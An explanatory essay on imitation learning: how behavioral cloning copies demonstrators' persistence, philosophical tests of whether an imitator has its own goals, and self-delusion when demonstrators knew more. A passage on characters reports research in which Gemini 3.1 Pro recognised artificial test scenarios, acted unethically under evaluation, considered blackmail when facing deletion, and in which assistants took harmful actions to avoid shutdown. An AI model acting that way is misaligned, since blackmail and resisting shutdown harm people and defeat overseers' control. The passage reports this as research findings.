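# How imitation learning copies the persistence of goal-directed demonstrators

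## What imitation learning copies from someone pursuing a goal

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the imitator, learns how to act from recordings of a demonstrator, usually a person but sometimes another program. Engineers choose the method when a task is easier to show than to specify. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the example of robotic grasping, where showing a robot how to grasp something is simple but writing a formula that rewards good grasps is hard. The same approach has produced self-driving cars, game-playing programs and systems that write text.

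Demonstrators nearly always want something, such as a driver who wants to get home or a programmer who wants the tests to pass. When their first approach fails, they try another, and the recordings include both attempts. A system that copies these recordings well will retry and reroute much as the people did, and an observer may conclude that the system wants something too. Whether the observer is right depends partly on what the system learns from the recordings.

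### Behavioral cloning

The simplest kind of imitation learning, behavioral cloning, turns acting into a prediction problem. Someone collects trajectories, each a sequence of observations and actions from one attempt at a task. A learning program then adjusts a model until it gives high probability to whatever the demonstrator did next. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) credits the method to Dean Pomerleau, who in the late 1980s worked on a neural network for driving a vehicle. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

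$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right].$$

Here $s$ is the situation as the imitator sees it, $a$ is the action the demonstrator took, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the imitator gave to that action. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the recordings. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 if the imitator gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave it 0.1. After training, the imitator draws an action from its own probabilities, observes the result and draws again.

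This formula has no term for how well the demonstrations went. Foster and colleagues stress that the learner observes no reward, and their analysis allows the demonstrator to be any policy, good or bad (a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation). Researchers in the field call the demonstrator an "expert" regardless. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, add that it is often unclear what the demonstrator was trying to maximize, perhaps even to the demonstrator. The goal affects the recordings only through the demonstrator's actions and their results.

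The imitator with the lowest expected loss takes each action as often as the demonstrator took it in the same situation, including rare actions, rather than always picking the demonstrator's most frequent one. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) splits the expected loss into two parts. The first is the entropy of the demonstrator's choices, meaning how unpredictable they are even to someone who knows the probability of each action. The second is the divergence between the demonstrator's probabilities and the imitator's. Training can reduce only the divergence, which reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

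The result extends from single actions to whole attempts. Foster and colleagues show that minimizing this loss amounts to estimating the demonstrator's entire distribution over trajectories. Suppose that the learner chooses among $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, that one of them is the demonstrator's, and that it has $n$ recorded trajectories. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

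where $D_H$, the Hellinger distance, measures how far the imitator's distribution over trajectories lies from the demonstrator's. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, spell out a consequence: if one scores sequences between 0 and 1 on any property, the imitator's average score falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $D_H$. The property could be "contains a second attempt after a failure". Scoring the opposite property gives the same limit in the other direction. With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and 95% confidence, the imitator's rate of second attempts must lie within about 4.5 percentage points of the demonstrator's. Persistence needs no special treatment here. It is one more statistic of the recordings, and the imitator gets it right for the same reason that it gets the others right.

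The guarantee assumes that the demonstrator's choices depended only on things the imitator can also see. Zhang and colleagues describe drone footage of a motorway that shows every car's position and speed but not the tail lights the drivers were reacting to. Hidden information includes anything the demonstrator knew or wanted that affected their choices but that the imitator can't see.

### Language models as imitators

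A language model is a sequence model, which predicts the next item of a sequence from all the earlier ones. Its items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Rohatgi and colleagues show that training it to predict the next token is a special case of behavioral cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the "environment" only appends that token to the text. The loss is the one above, summed over the tokens. The demonstrators are whoever wrote the training text.

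Language models learn from most of their training data by imitation. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two phases of training as mainly imitation by next-token prediction: pretraining, the long first phase on large amounts of text, and supervised fine-tuning, a later phase on chosen examples. Much of that text records people pursuing goals. For example, a user in a support forum reports that one fix failed, tries the next, and writes again when the third one works.

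Text differs from a recording of someone's hands because writers edit. A published proof seldom includes the approaches its author abandoned, whereas a log of a robot operator's movements includes every fumble. A language model can presumably learn more persistence from its demonstrators when more of their failed attempts remain in the text.

When a sequence model acts, it predicts from a sequence that includes its own earlier outputs. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that this can cause errors when the demonstrator knew something the model can't observe. The model may then treat its own actions as evidence of what the demonstrator knew, an error they call self-delusion.

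### Persistence and repetition

Persisting after a failure can mean continuing in the same way or finding another way to reach the goal. William James (1918) gives the classic examples in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890. Iron filings drawn to a magnet press against a card placed over its poles for as long as the card stays there, although the way around its edge is open. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog searches about, swims back down and escapes under the rim. The filings follow a fixed path whether or not it leads to the magnet, but with the lover, James writes, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely."

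Persistence here means continuing towards the same end when the first means fail, by trying others, as the frog does. A program that sends the same faulty command forty times is only repeating an action, as the filings do, even if it looks determined.

James took the pursuit of ends by a choice of means as the mark of mind. He also saw that outward usefulness can be a misleading sign of mind, since digestion and plant growth serve the organism but most people attribute them to automatic mechanism. Physiologists of his time therefore looked for a harder test, altering the machinery to see whether the result stayed the same. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes the acid off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. Pflüger and Lewes, two of the writers James cites, inferred from this that the first movement had a purpose. James reports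 the argument but declines to say whether it is adequate.

In William James's examples, a useful action comes either from a mechanism that pushes from behind or from an idea of the goal. Imitation is a third possibility, which he had no reason to consider. A mechanical frog trained on thousands of recordings of real frogs escaping from jars would go down and round the rim as they did, whereas James's bubbles stay trapped under the jar. A goal does explain why the mechanical frog's route varies, but that goal belonged to the real frogs.

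### The jammed drawer

Suppose people try to open a jammed drawer. Everyone pulls first. After any failed attempt, 60% of them jiggle the drawer, 30% push it in and then pull, and 10% give up. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume these rates never change and the drawer never opens.

A perfect imitator reproduces the rates in the recordings. Each of its attempts has a 10% chance of being the last, so it makes $1/0.1 = 10$ attempts on average: the first pull, then about six jiggles and three push-and-pulls. In roughly one run in eight, it makes more than twenty. It also varies its methods, which makes this persistence rather than repetition. No term in the loss refers to an open drawer. If the drawer opens, the imitator stops pulling because people in the recordings stopped pulling once a drawer was open. Copying therefore accounts for the varied methods, the long persistence and the stopping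 on success that an observer would see.

The loss penalizes an imitator for any departure from the people's behaviour, including being more determined than they were. The table compares four imitators by their average loss on the choices people made after a failure.

| Imitator | Jiggle | Push, then pull | Give up | Average loss | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 | 10 |
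| More stubborn | 66% | 33% | 1% | 1.04 | 100 |
| Quicker to quit | 40% | 20% | 40% | 1.12 | 2.5 |
| Nearly always jiggles | 89% | 1% | 10% | 1.68 | 10 |

The stubborn imitator would open more drawers if some of them took thirty attempts to open. Cloning would still train it to give up more often, because people do. The last imitator makes as many attempts as the perfect copy but almost never uses the second method, and it has the highest loss of the four.

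In *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) recorded people operating a simulated robot arm at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons. The operators played without an assigned task and often reached the same result in several ways. The researchers then cloned policies from this play and from expert demonstrations of single tasks, without using any reward. The policies cloned from play kept retrying until they succeeded, but those cloned from expert demonstrations did not.

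The natural explanation is that the play recordings contained more ways of getting to the same place and the imitators copied them. Another possible explanation is that the play-trained arm had more to draw on after a slip, because play covered about four times as much of the space of possible interactions as the demonstrations of all 18 test tasks did. The goal that the arm kept working towards was also present in the system, as a target state that a user chose and supplied as input. In the fuller of the two methods that Lynch and colleagues tried, the arm drew a new plan about once a second from those that fitted the current state and the target, which alone lets it make second attempts.

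### Two explanations of the same behaviour

The drawer imitator's behaviour can be explained in two ways. It may have a goal of its own and try the second method because that might open the drawer, though what having a goal requires is disputed. Or it may show borrowed persistence, which means that it persists because its demonstrators did, and no goal of its own explains what it does. Borrowed persistence is no less effective, since jiggling that would open the drawer will open it whether or not the imitator has a goal.

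In situations like the recorded ones, a system with a goal of its own and a system that copied the demonstrators' persistence can give up at the same rates, so watching more drawers of the same sort will not distinguish them. Their behavior should differ where the demonstrators' habits and the supposed goal would lead to different actions. For example, if a light showed that the next pull was certain to work, a system that wanted the drawer open would be unlikely to keep giving up 10% of the time, but an imitator whose recordings contained no such light might. Even this test isn't conclusive, because an imitator trained on many tasks may have copied the habit of carrying on when success is near from other people in other situations.

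One source of evidence is the system's training history, specifically whose attempts it trained on and what scored them. Off-policy training, which includes behavioral cloning, uses sequences that the demonstrator produced. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the version for language models as training a student on a teacher's fixed outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy training to watching a grandmaster, whose strong moves come in positions that a novice rarely reaches. In on-policy training, the learner produces the sequences and training corrects them. This can still be imitation, since in some methods the learner acts and the demonstrator then marks what he or she would have done at each step.

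Outcome training scores the system's own attempts by whether they succeeded. It includes reinforcement learning, which makes actions from high-scoring attempts more likely, and the simpler method of retraining the system on its successes. In the drawer example, success first enters the training signal here. An attempt that ends in giving up scores nothing, so the rate of giving up should fall below 10%, and the split between jiggling and pushing should shift towards whichever opens more drawers. The trained system will then persist longer than any of the people it learned from, and their rates alone will no longer explain its behaviour.

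## Conceptual arguments about when a copied goal belongs to the copier

Writers on the subject use at least three criteria to decide whether a system that persists longer than its demonstrators has a goal of its own, and an imitator can meet one criterion but fail another. One is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different consequences. Another is whether attributing a goal to the system helps an observer predict it. A third, historical criterion is whether training kept the behaviour because of what it achieved rather than because it matched a recording.

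### Sensitivity to consequences

A rat trained to press a lever for food may press it to get the food, or out of a habit triggered by the sight of the lever. In the early 1980s the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson distinguished the two with a method called outcome devaluation. They trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they paired the pellets with an injection that made the rats ill, until the rats no longer wanted them. When the rats returned to the lever, it delivered nothing, so they could not learn by pressing that the food was now unpleasant. They still pressed less than rats that wanted the pellets, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing after the same treatment, which showed that their pressing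 no longer depended on wanting the food.

The imitator trained on people pulling at a jammed drawer would fail this test. Suppose people learn that the drawer contains a wasps' nest. They would stop pulling, but the imitator, whose recordings include no wasps, would keep pulling and jiggling as often as before.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, base a formal definition of an agent on a similar idea, but they vary the effects of actions as well as the value of outcomes. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if it learned that its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

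Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right wins the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left after enough trials to notice the change. It will also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the experimenter makes the ice carry the mouse the wrong way three times out of four. Such experiments can also distinguish an end from a means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to adjust to changes in the ice, which indicates that position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese.

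Kenton and colleagues conclude from this definition that a thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone converted its heater into a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the conversion. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, because it is frozen, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

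This allowance extends to imitators only if the process that creates them includes the demonstrators, because cloning alone doesn't adapt to the world. Suppose someone alters the drawer so that jiggling jams it tighter. If engineers record people at the altered drawer and train a new imitator, it will jiggle less because the people adapted. If the engineers run the training again on the old recordings, they will get the old imitator back, because cloning learns only from the recordings. Reinforcement learning at the altered drawer would produce a different policy, because the system's own attempts would fail there.

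### Predictive usefulness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett has a more permissive standard. He holds that an observer may treat something as having beliefs and desires to the extent that this helps to predict what it does, an approach he calls the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn it into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of description. A "device" description goes straight from what the system senses to what it does, while an "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it with occasional errors. Starting from even odds,

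$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the behaviour, and $M_d$ is the same average for the device descriptions.

The researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds strongly favoured a device description, since a few fixed reactions are enough to produce circles. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36.

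This method doesn't require the system to plan. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network from DeepMind's AlphaGo, which can play Go at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. DeepMind began by training such a network to predict the moves of strong human players, and "it wants to win" would already have described that pure imitator fairly well.

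MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score in place of a choice between two categories. The score is the improvement in prediction that an observer gets from assuming that the system pursues a given goal, compared with assuming that it acts at random. For a single choice among $|A|$ actions it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right].$$

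Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, and $U$ represents the goal by giving each result a number for how good it is. $\pi_\beta$ is the policy of a hypothetical pursuer of that goal. A larger $\beta$ means the pursuer favours better actions more strongly. For example, a mouse might see which side the cheese is on and go there 80% of the time. The best-fitting pursuer also goes there 80% of the time. Under that pursuer's policy, the mouse's choices have an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 under a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores zero.

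A mechanical mouse cloned perfectly from the first mouse also goes to the cheese 80% of the time and also scores 0.19. The two scores must match in the same grid, because the policy is the only fact about the mouse that the formula uses. Anyone who uses this criterion must therefore attribute the demonstrator's goal to any sufficiently good copy.

That conclusion looks less impressive given that MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. In an experiment on a grid with a cliff along one edge, they widened the target from one square to four, and the best policy's score for reaching it went down. More policies do well on an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at the target. But an imitator's success isn't random either. The serious alternative to "it wants the cheese" is "it copies a mouse that wanted the cheese",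 and the score does not compare those two. The device descriptions in *Agents and Devices* could include a copier, and for an observer who has the recordings, "it does what the demonstrators did" is a short description. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probabilities depend on the observer's background knowledge, so two people watching the same imitator could reasonably reach different verdicts if only one knew how it was made.

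Kenton and colleagues object to the device-or-agent calculation because it considers only what a system actually does, and so might count the rock in the pipe as an agent. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own measure. A goal may predict behaviour well in the usual situations but badly elsewhere, perhaps because it happens to coincide with the true goal in the usual ones. They suggest that causal interventions could distinguish such a goal from the true one.

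### The history of the behaviour

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that whether a system is an agent depends on its origins, so two systems with the same policy can differ in whether they are agents. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action, in which an internal state causes the behaviour, and learning has connected the two because the state indicates something about the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets is acting in this sense, because its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in front of it, and reward connects that state to pecking.

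Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too weak, because AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels photographs, meets them. A pattern of activity in the network indicates a panda, and training connects that pattern to the label "panda" because it indicates a panda. But AlexNet doesn't pursue anything. Its label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph it receives next, and its training gives it the correct answer for each photograph separately.

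He therefore also requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value. This means that the learning process uses information about how outputs change later inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback over whole episodes. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, is an example. The program keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each state. Suppose a game gives a reward only after the last of three moves. The estimate for the last move rises first. On a later attempt, the estimate for the middle move rises because it leads to a state where a valuable move is available, and eventually the estimate for the opening move rises too. The program learns to make the opening move because of where it leads, even though the move itself brings no reward.

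An imitator may make the same opening move as the demonstrator, but it learned the move because the recording contained it at that point. Butlin considers a system trained to copy the known policy of another system, which was itself trained by reinforcement learning. The copy learns by supervised learning, which supplies a correct answer for each input. He denies that the copy is an agent, and says that talk of instrumental value in it would "merely be an interpretative gloss". The recordings contain the moves because they were useful, but their usefulness played no part in the copy's own learning.

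Butlin's view and that of Kenton and colleagues agree about the simple imitator but disagree about a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. Kenton and colleagues generally don't count such a policy as an agent, because it no longer adapts. Butlin does, because its actions still result from a process that selected them for their effects. The rats with long training show why the dispute is hard to settle, since their lever-pressing had been selected for its effects but no longer responded to the value of the food. Butlin notes that he doesn't use "goal" in the psychologists' sense, which contrasts goals with habits, so he can accept that the rats were acting habitually and still call them agents.

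Strangely, the historical criterion implies that if the copy and the original had identical weights (the numbers that determine a network's outputs), one would be an agent and the other would not, even though they would respond identically to every input. Butlin accepts a similar conclusion about a stock example in philosophy, an exact replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. On his view, the replica would not immediately be an agent. Training history can matter even to someone who only wants to predict what a system will do. Nobody can test a large network in every situation it might meet, and knowing what its training rewarded can help to guess what it will do in the untested ones.

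Basic language models don't meet Butlin's condition. During pretraining, the model's predictions don't affect the text it sees next, so it can't learn to choose a word for what that word will make possible. In use, each word the model produces becomes part of its input, and planning ahead would help, but pretraining never scored the model for planning. Butlin allows that a chatbot with a different design could take instrumental actions if it could predict how a user would reply, evaluate the conversations that might follow, and choose its words accordingly.

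Butlin's condition is harder to apply when engineers discard failed demonstrations and clone only the successful ones. Success then influences what the imitator learns, but the successful actions are the demonstrator's. The condition probably excludes this case, because the imitator gets no information about what its own outputs lead to. The condition looks much easier to meet if the engineers instead retrain the system on its own successes, as some outcome training does.

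### Imitators that infer goals

The drawer imitator fails the causal test because its recordings show only one kind of drawer and one kind of response. A better-trained imitator might pass. Suppose its recordings cover thousands of drawers, doors and lids, many of them tampered with. Some lift instead of sliding, some carry a note about a broken handle, and some contain things that nobody wants. The people in the recordings adapted to each change, so an imitator that ignored the changes would predict them badly. How a person handles an unfamiliar catch depends on their goal, so an imitator that can infer the goal will predict better. If it read a note about wasps, it would stop pulling, as the people would, because pulling would now have different consequences.

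The definition in *Discovering Agents* does not rule this out. A frozen policy cannot learn about a change through further training, but it can respond to a change that is shown or described in its input. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell humans in ordinary language that the consequences of their actions have changed, and one can tell a language model in the same way.

A formula shows how goals enter the predictions. If $g$ stands for the demonstrator's goal and $h$ for everything that has happened so far, the imitator with the lowest expected loss chooses its next action with probability

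$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_g P(g \mid h)\, \pi_g(a \mid h),$$

where $\pi_g$ is how people with goal $g$ behave. Suppose that half of the people at a desk want the drawer open and half want the cupboard open. At each step they reach for the thing they want 90% of the time and for the other thing 10% of the time. With no history to go on, the imitator reaches for either with probability 0.5. After one reach for the drawer, the probability that this person wants the drawer is 0.9, so the imitator reaches for it again with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. After two reaches the figure is 0.89. In two steps the imitator has gone from having no preference to behaving almost exactly like someone who wants the drawer open.

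A network can get these numbers right without representing goals separately, since a long list of rules about notes and catches would predict the recorded cases equally well. Accurate predictions on those cases are therefore weak evidence that the network has inferred anyone's goal. Better evidence would come from testing new combinations of changes, such as a lid that lifts and also has a broken handle, which the old rules don't cover but where one could still predict the behavior from the goal.

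Even if the network infers goals, one can argue that the goal still belongs to whoever it is copying. If the same network is shown a parent fitting a child lock, it will work to keep the drawer shut as skilfully as it worked to open it. On this view, because its goal changes with the context, the network has a good model of other people's goals rather than goals of its own.

But changing goals can't be enough to disqualify a copier. In one trial in *Agents and Devices*, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent description beat the device descriptions by a wide margin when the researchers allowed agent descriptions to switch goals occasionally, but the device descriptions won when they didn't. People also take goals from their surroundings, as a locksmith does when opening whichever door the customer points to. For systems that receive their goal as an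 instruction, MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the things the goal is about. The lasting goal is then, in effect, to bring about whatever the instruction describes.

The locksmith also has reasons for taking on the customer's goal, such as wanting to be paid, and will turn down some jobs because of them. A pure imitator's training gives it no such reasons. The loss rewarded it for matching recordings, but that does not mean it aims to match them. Similarly, a rat that learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing when it no longer wants the food.

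The reply is also harder to defend when the imitator runs alone. At the desk, its first reach is equally likely to be for the drawer or the cupboard, and its second reach repeats the first with probability 0.82. When it reaches for the drawer, no demonstrator has chosen the drawer on that occasion. One can say that the goal belongs to a hypothetical person like those in the recordings, but this person exists only as a pattern in the imitator's predictions. Self-delusion does little harm here, because overall the runs still divide evenly between drawer and cupboard, as the recordings did. It can do more harm if, for example, the imitator treats its own first reach as evidence of which drawer contains a key.

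The two sides predict different behaviour when the demonstrator would fail. Suppose an imitator has correctly inferred that a clumsy person wants the drawer open, and could also work out a better grip. It will fumble as often as the person would if it only models the person's goal, but it should use the better grip if it has taken over the goal. Cloning favours fumbling, because any improvement on the demonstrator increases the loss. The reply therefore holds for an ideal imitator, even one that passes the causal test over a wide range of changes. Real networks only approximate this ideal, and later training may reward the better grip.

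### Characters and the systems that play them

The same reply has become a general account of what language models are. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that a model predicting the next word can infer and represent the beliefs and aims of the likely author of the text so far. A model could then represent a different author for each document without having aims that hold across all of them. Murray Shanahan and two co-authors recommended in 2023 that people describe a chatbot as playing a role. In their example, a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot, asking it to think of an object, questioning it and then regenerating its final answer several times. The chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, so it had not settled on one at the start, whereas a person playing the game would have.

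The online essay *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* describes two versions of this view and argues for moving beyond them. In the simulator version, the model generates characters and scenes, has no stable core and borrows any structure from what it simulates. In the persona version, which developed from the first, the model simulates a particular character or archetype. The essay argues that current models no longer fit this view well, because software now carries out what they write, so the effects of their outputs come back to them as inputs, and because training after the imitation phase narrows the range of characters they readily play.

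If a model nearly always produces the same character, saying that the goal changes with the context is no longer a good reason to deny that the goal is the model's. Whether the goal then belongs to the model or to the character may be mostly a question of wording. An actor playing Romeo has other goals, so he will stop climbing the wall if the stage catches fire. A pure imitator has no actor behind the character who could interrupt it like this, although it may copy people in the recordings who stop for fires.

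The essay cites results from Google DeepMind's interpretability team as support. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized in its reasoning that a test scenario was artificial, and when it thought it was being evaluated, it still behaved unethically about a quarter of the time. It tended to behave well if it suspected a trap, and was more willing to misbehave if it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation. In one scenario, the model faced deletion and had material it could use to blackmail someone, and it commented that this "perfectly fits the scenario". The essay infers that the model was continuing the most coherent story and had no stable preference about the outcome. But a system with a stable aversion to real harm might also blackmail a developer it believed was fictional. The essay also cites an experiment that varied how an assistant's instructions described its identity. This changed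 how often the assistant took a harmful action to avoid shutdown about as much as changing its stated goal did. That result fits borrowed goals better, although an assistant's own goal could also depend on what it believes itself to be.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* defines a goal as a belief that the system considers probable and that depends on its actions. For example, "I will be hydrated" is a goal for someone about to pick up a glass of water. The jammed drawer is a counterexample. The imitator there is certain to give up eventually. If it can predict this about itself, "I will give up" is both probable and dependent on its actions, so by this definition its goal would be to give up, not to open the drawer. The essay concedes that its definition does not yet cover long shots such as winning an Olympic medal, but the definition also counts a foreseeable failure as a goal.

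### Whether anyone can measure a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reject the assumption that whether a system has a goal is an objective fact. They argue against both tests of behaviour and tests of a network's internals.

Their simplest case against behavioural tests is a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. The mouse may be searching hard, but all paths are equally good, so MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero whether it searches or wanders. The people at the drawer that never opens want it open, but they also score zero with respect to an open drawer because nothing they do can open it. MacDermott and colleagues intended this result, since they hold that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. But their score therefore misses persistence at hopeless tasks, where persistence is easiest to see.

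Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how precisely to specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese today or an end to its hunger, and in an ordinary grid all of these goals lead to the same path. With two mice the calculations get harder, because the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to solve the problem grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

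Rajcic and Søgaard argue against internal tests on the grounds that different networks may implement the same goal in different ways, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without any representation of cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because separating clusters of points does not involve pursuing anything. The weights also probably contained the information, since multiplying a linear network's layers together gives its decision boundary, which should differ between tasks whose clusters lie in different places. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the choice of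 classifier may explain the failure. The experiment does not bear directly on work on larger networks, which usually examines their activity while they run.

Some researchers conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well an observer's model fits a system, and they recommend watching systems in realistic simulations without attributing goals to them. They suggest observing persistence, among other features, but a simulation alone would not show whether an imitator had copied it.

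Their point about how finely goals are specified does apply to copied persistence. The drawer imitator behaves exactly like a system whose goal is to open drawers the way the demonstrators do and to give up as often as they do. If goals can be that specific, any behaviour counts as goal-directed. The question of whether an imitator has a goal is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which goals count. Even without an agreed theory of goals, one can establish whether a system's behaviour changes when the effects of its actions change, and what it was scored on in training. The table applies the criteria to three systems, taking the goal to be an open drawer and assuming that the system is able to open it.

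| System | Adapts when consequences change | A goal helps to predict it | Training selected actions for their results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed imitator | No, it continues the recorded habits | Yes, where it helped to predict the demonstrators | No |
| Goal-inferring imitator | Yes, for changes that it can detect and whose effect on the demonstrators it can predict | Yes, if the observer updates the goal with the context | No |
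| Outcome-trained system | The training process does; the frozen policy does only for changes that it can detect and has learned to handle | Yes, if the training worked | Yes, if the training credited actions for what they led to |

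## Theory of imitating a demonstrator who knew more

Imitators often can't see the information their demonstrators acted on. When they can't, they are no longer guaranteed to persist about as often as the demonstrators did. A mechanic may keep working at one bolt through a dozen failures because she knows the faulty part is behind it. Recordings of her work show the bolt and the failures, but not what she knew. An imitator can learn from them that whoever starts on a bolt stays with it, and then pick a bolt at random and stay with that one.

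### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues use a game to explain the problem. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. The demonstrator knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The recordings show which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside.

A model trained on these recordings predicts them as well as possible. Before the demonstrator moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the demonstrator opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty, because this demonstrator never opens the wrong box.

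When the model plays, it picks a box by sampling from its own probabilities, which amounts to tossing a coin. Its choice then becomes part of the sequence it uses to predict what comes next. In every recording that begins this way, a prize follows, so the model predicts a prize with probability 1 whichever box it picked, although the true probability is 1/2. More recordings would not correct this error, because none of them would contain a frog.

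*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the same error in a model of a stock trader. The trader can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, so profits on every trade. A model that learns from these trades without the trader's information will predict a profit from any trade of its own, although half of them will lose money.

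### Conditioning and intervening

Both of these models show self-delusion, since they treat an action they chose as if they had watched someone else choose it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a farmer uses a lawn sprinkler depending on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer something about the season, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season by doing so. Statisticians say that the onlooker conditions on the sprinkler and that the person who turns it on intervenes. They write an intervention as $\mathrm{do}(a)$.

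In the game, let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box that somebody opened and $o$ what was inside. Up to a rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The two calculations differ only in the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the demonstrator would open box $a$ if the prize were in box $\theta$. This factor belongs in the calculation when the demonstrator acts, because the demonstrator knew $\theta$, but not when the model acts, because the model chose without knowing $\theta$. The factor is 1 if the prize is in the chosen box and 0 if it is in the other, so including it raises the model's probability for the chosen box from 1/2 to 1 before anyone looks inside. Without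 the factor, the probability stays at 1/2.

Both formulas keep the last factor, $P(o \mid \theta, a)$, so a model that intervenes still learns from the results of its actions. If it opens a box and finds a frog, it can conclude that the prize is in the other box.

*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) made the same point years earlier, using the example of a statistician who fits a model to one observation and uses it to simulate a second. She would not update the model on the simulated number, because it only reflects what the model already assumed. She then discovers that the process she is studying produces its next output only after receiving her number, and in response to it. She needs the number to interpret that output, but the number itself is still not evidence about the process.

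### Five slot machines

The game with the frog ends when the box is opened, but persistence requires repeated attempts. To study these, Ortega and colleagues use a multi-armed bandit, a standard test problem named after slot machines. The player repeatedly pulls one of several levers, called arms, that pay out at different rates. In their version, the best of five arms pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The demonstrator, unlike the imitator, knows which arm is best. It pulls that arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

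The paper's rates let us calculate how a single failure affects an imitator that conditions on its own actions. Suppose it pulls arm 3 first and gets no reward. The demonstrator is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best arm as if another arm is. The pull is a third as likely to go unrewarded if arm 3 is best (25% against 75%). The odds of arm 3 against any other arm are therefore multiplied by $6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 2$, and the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%, even though the pull failed. An imitator that treats its pull as an intervention leaves out the factor of 6, so its probability for arm 3 falls to 7.7%.

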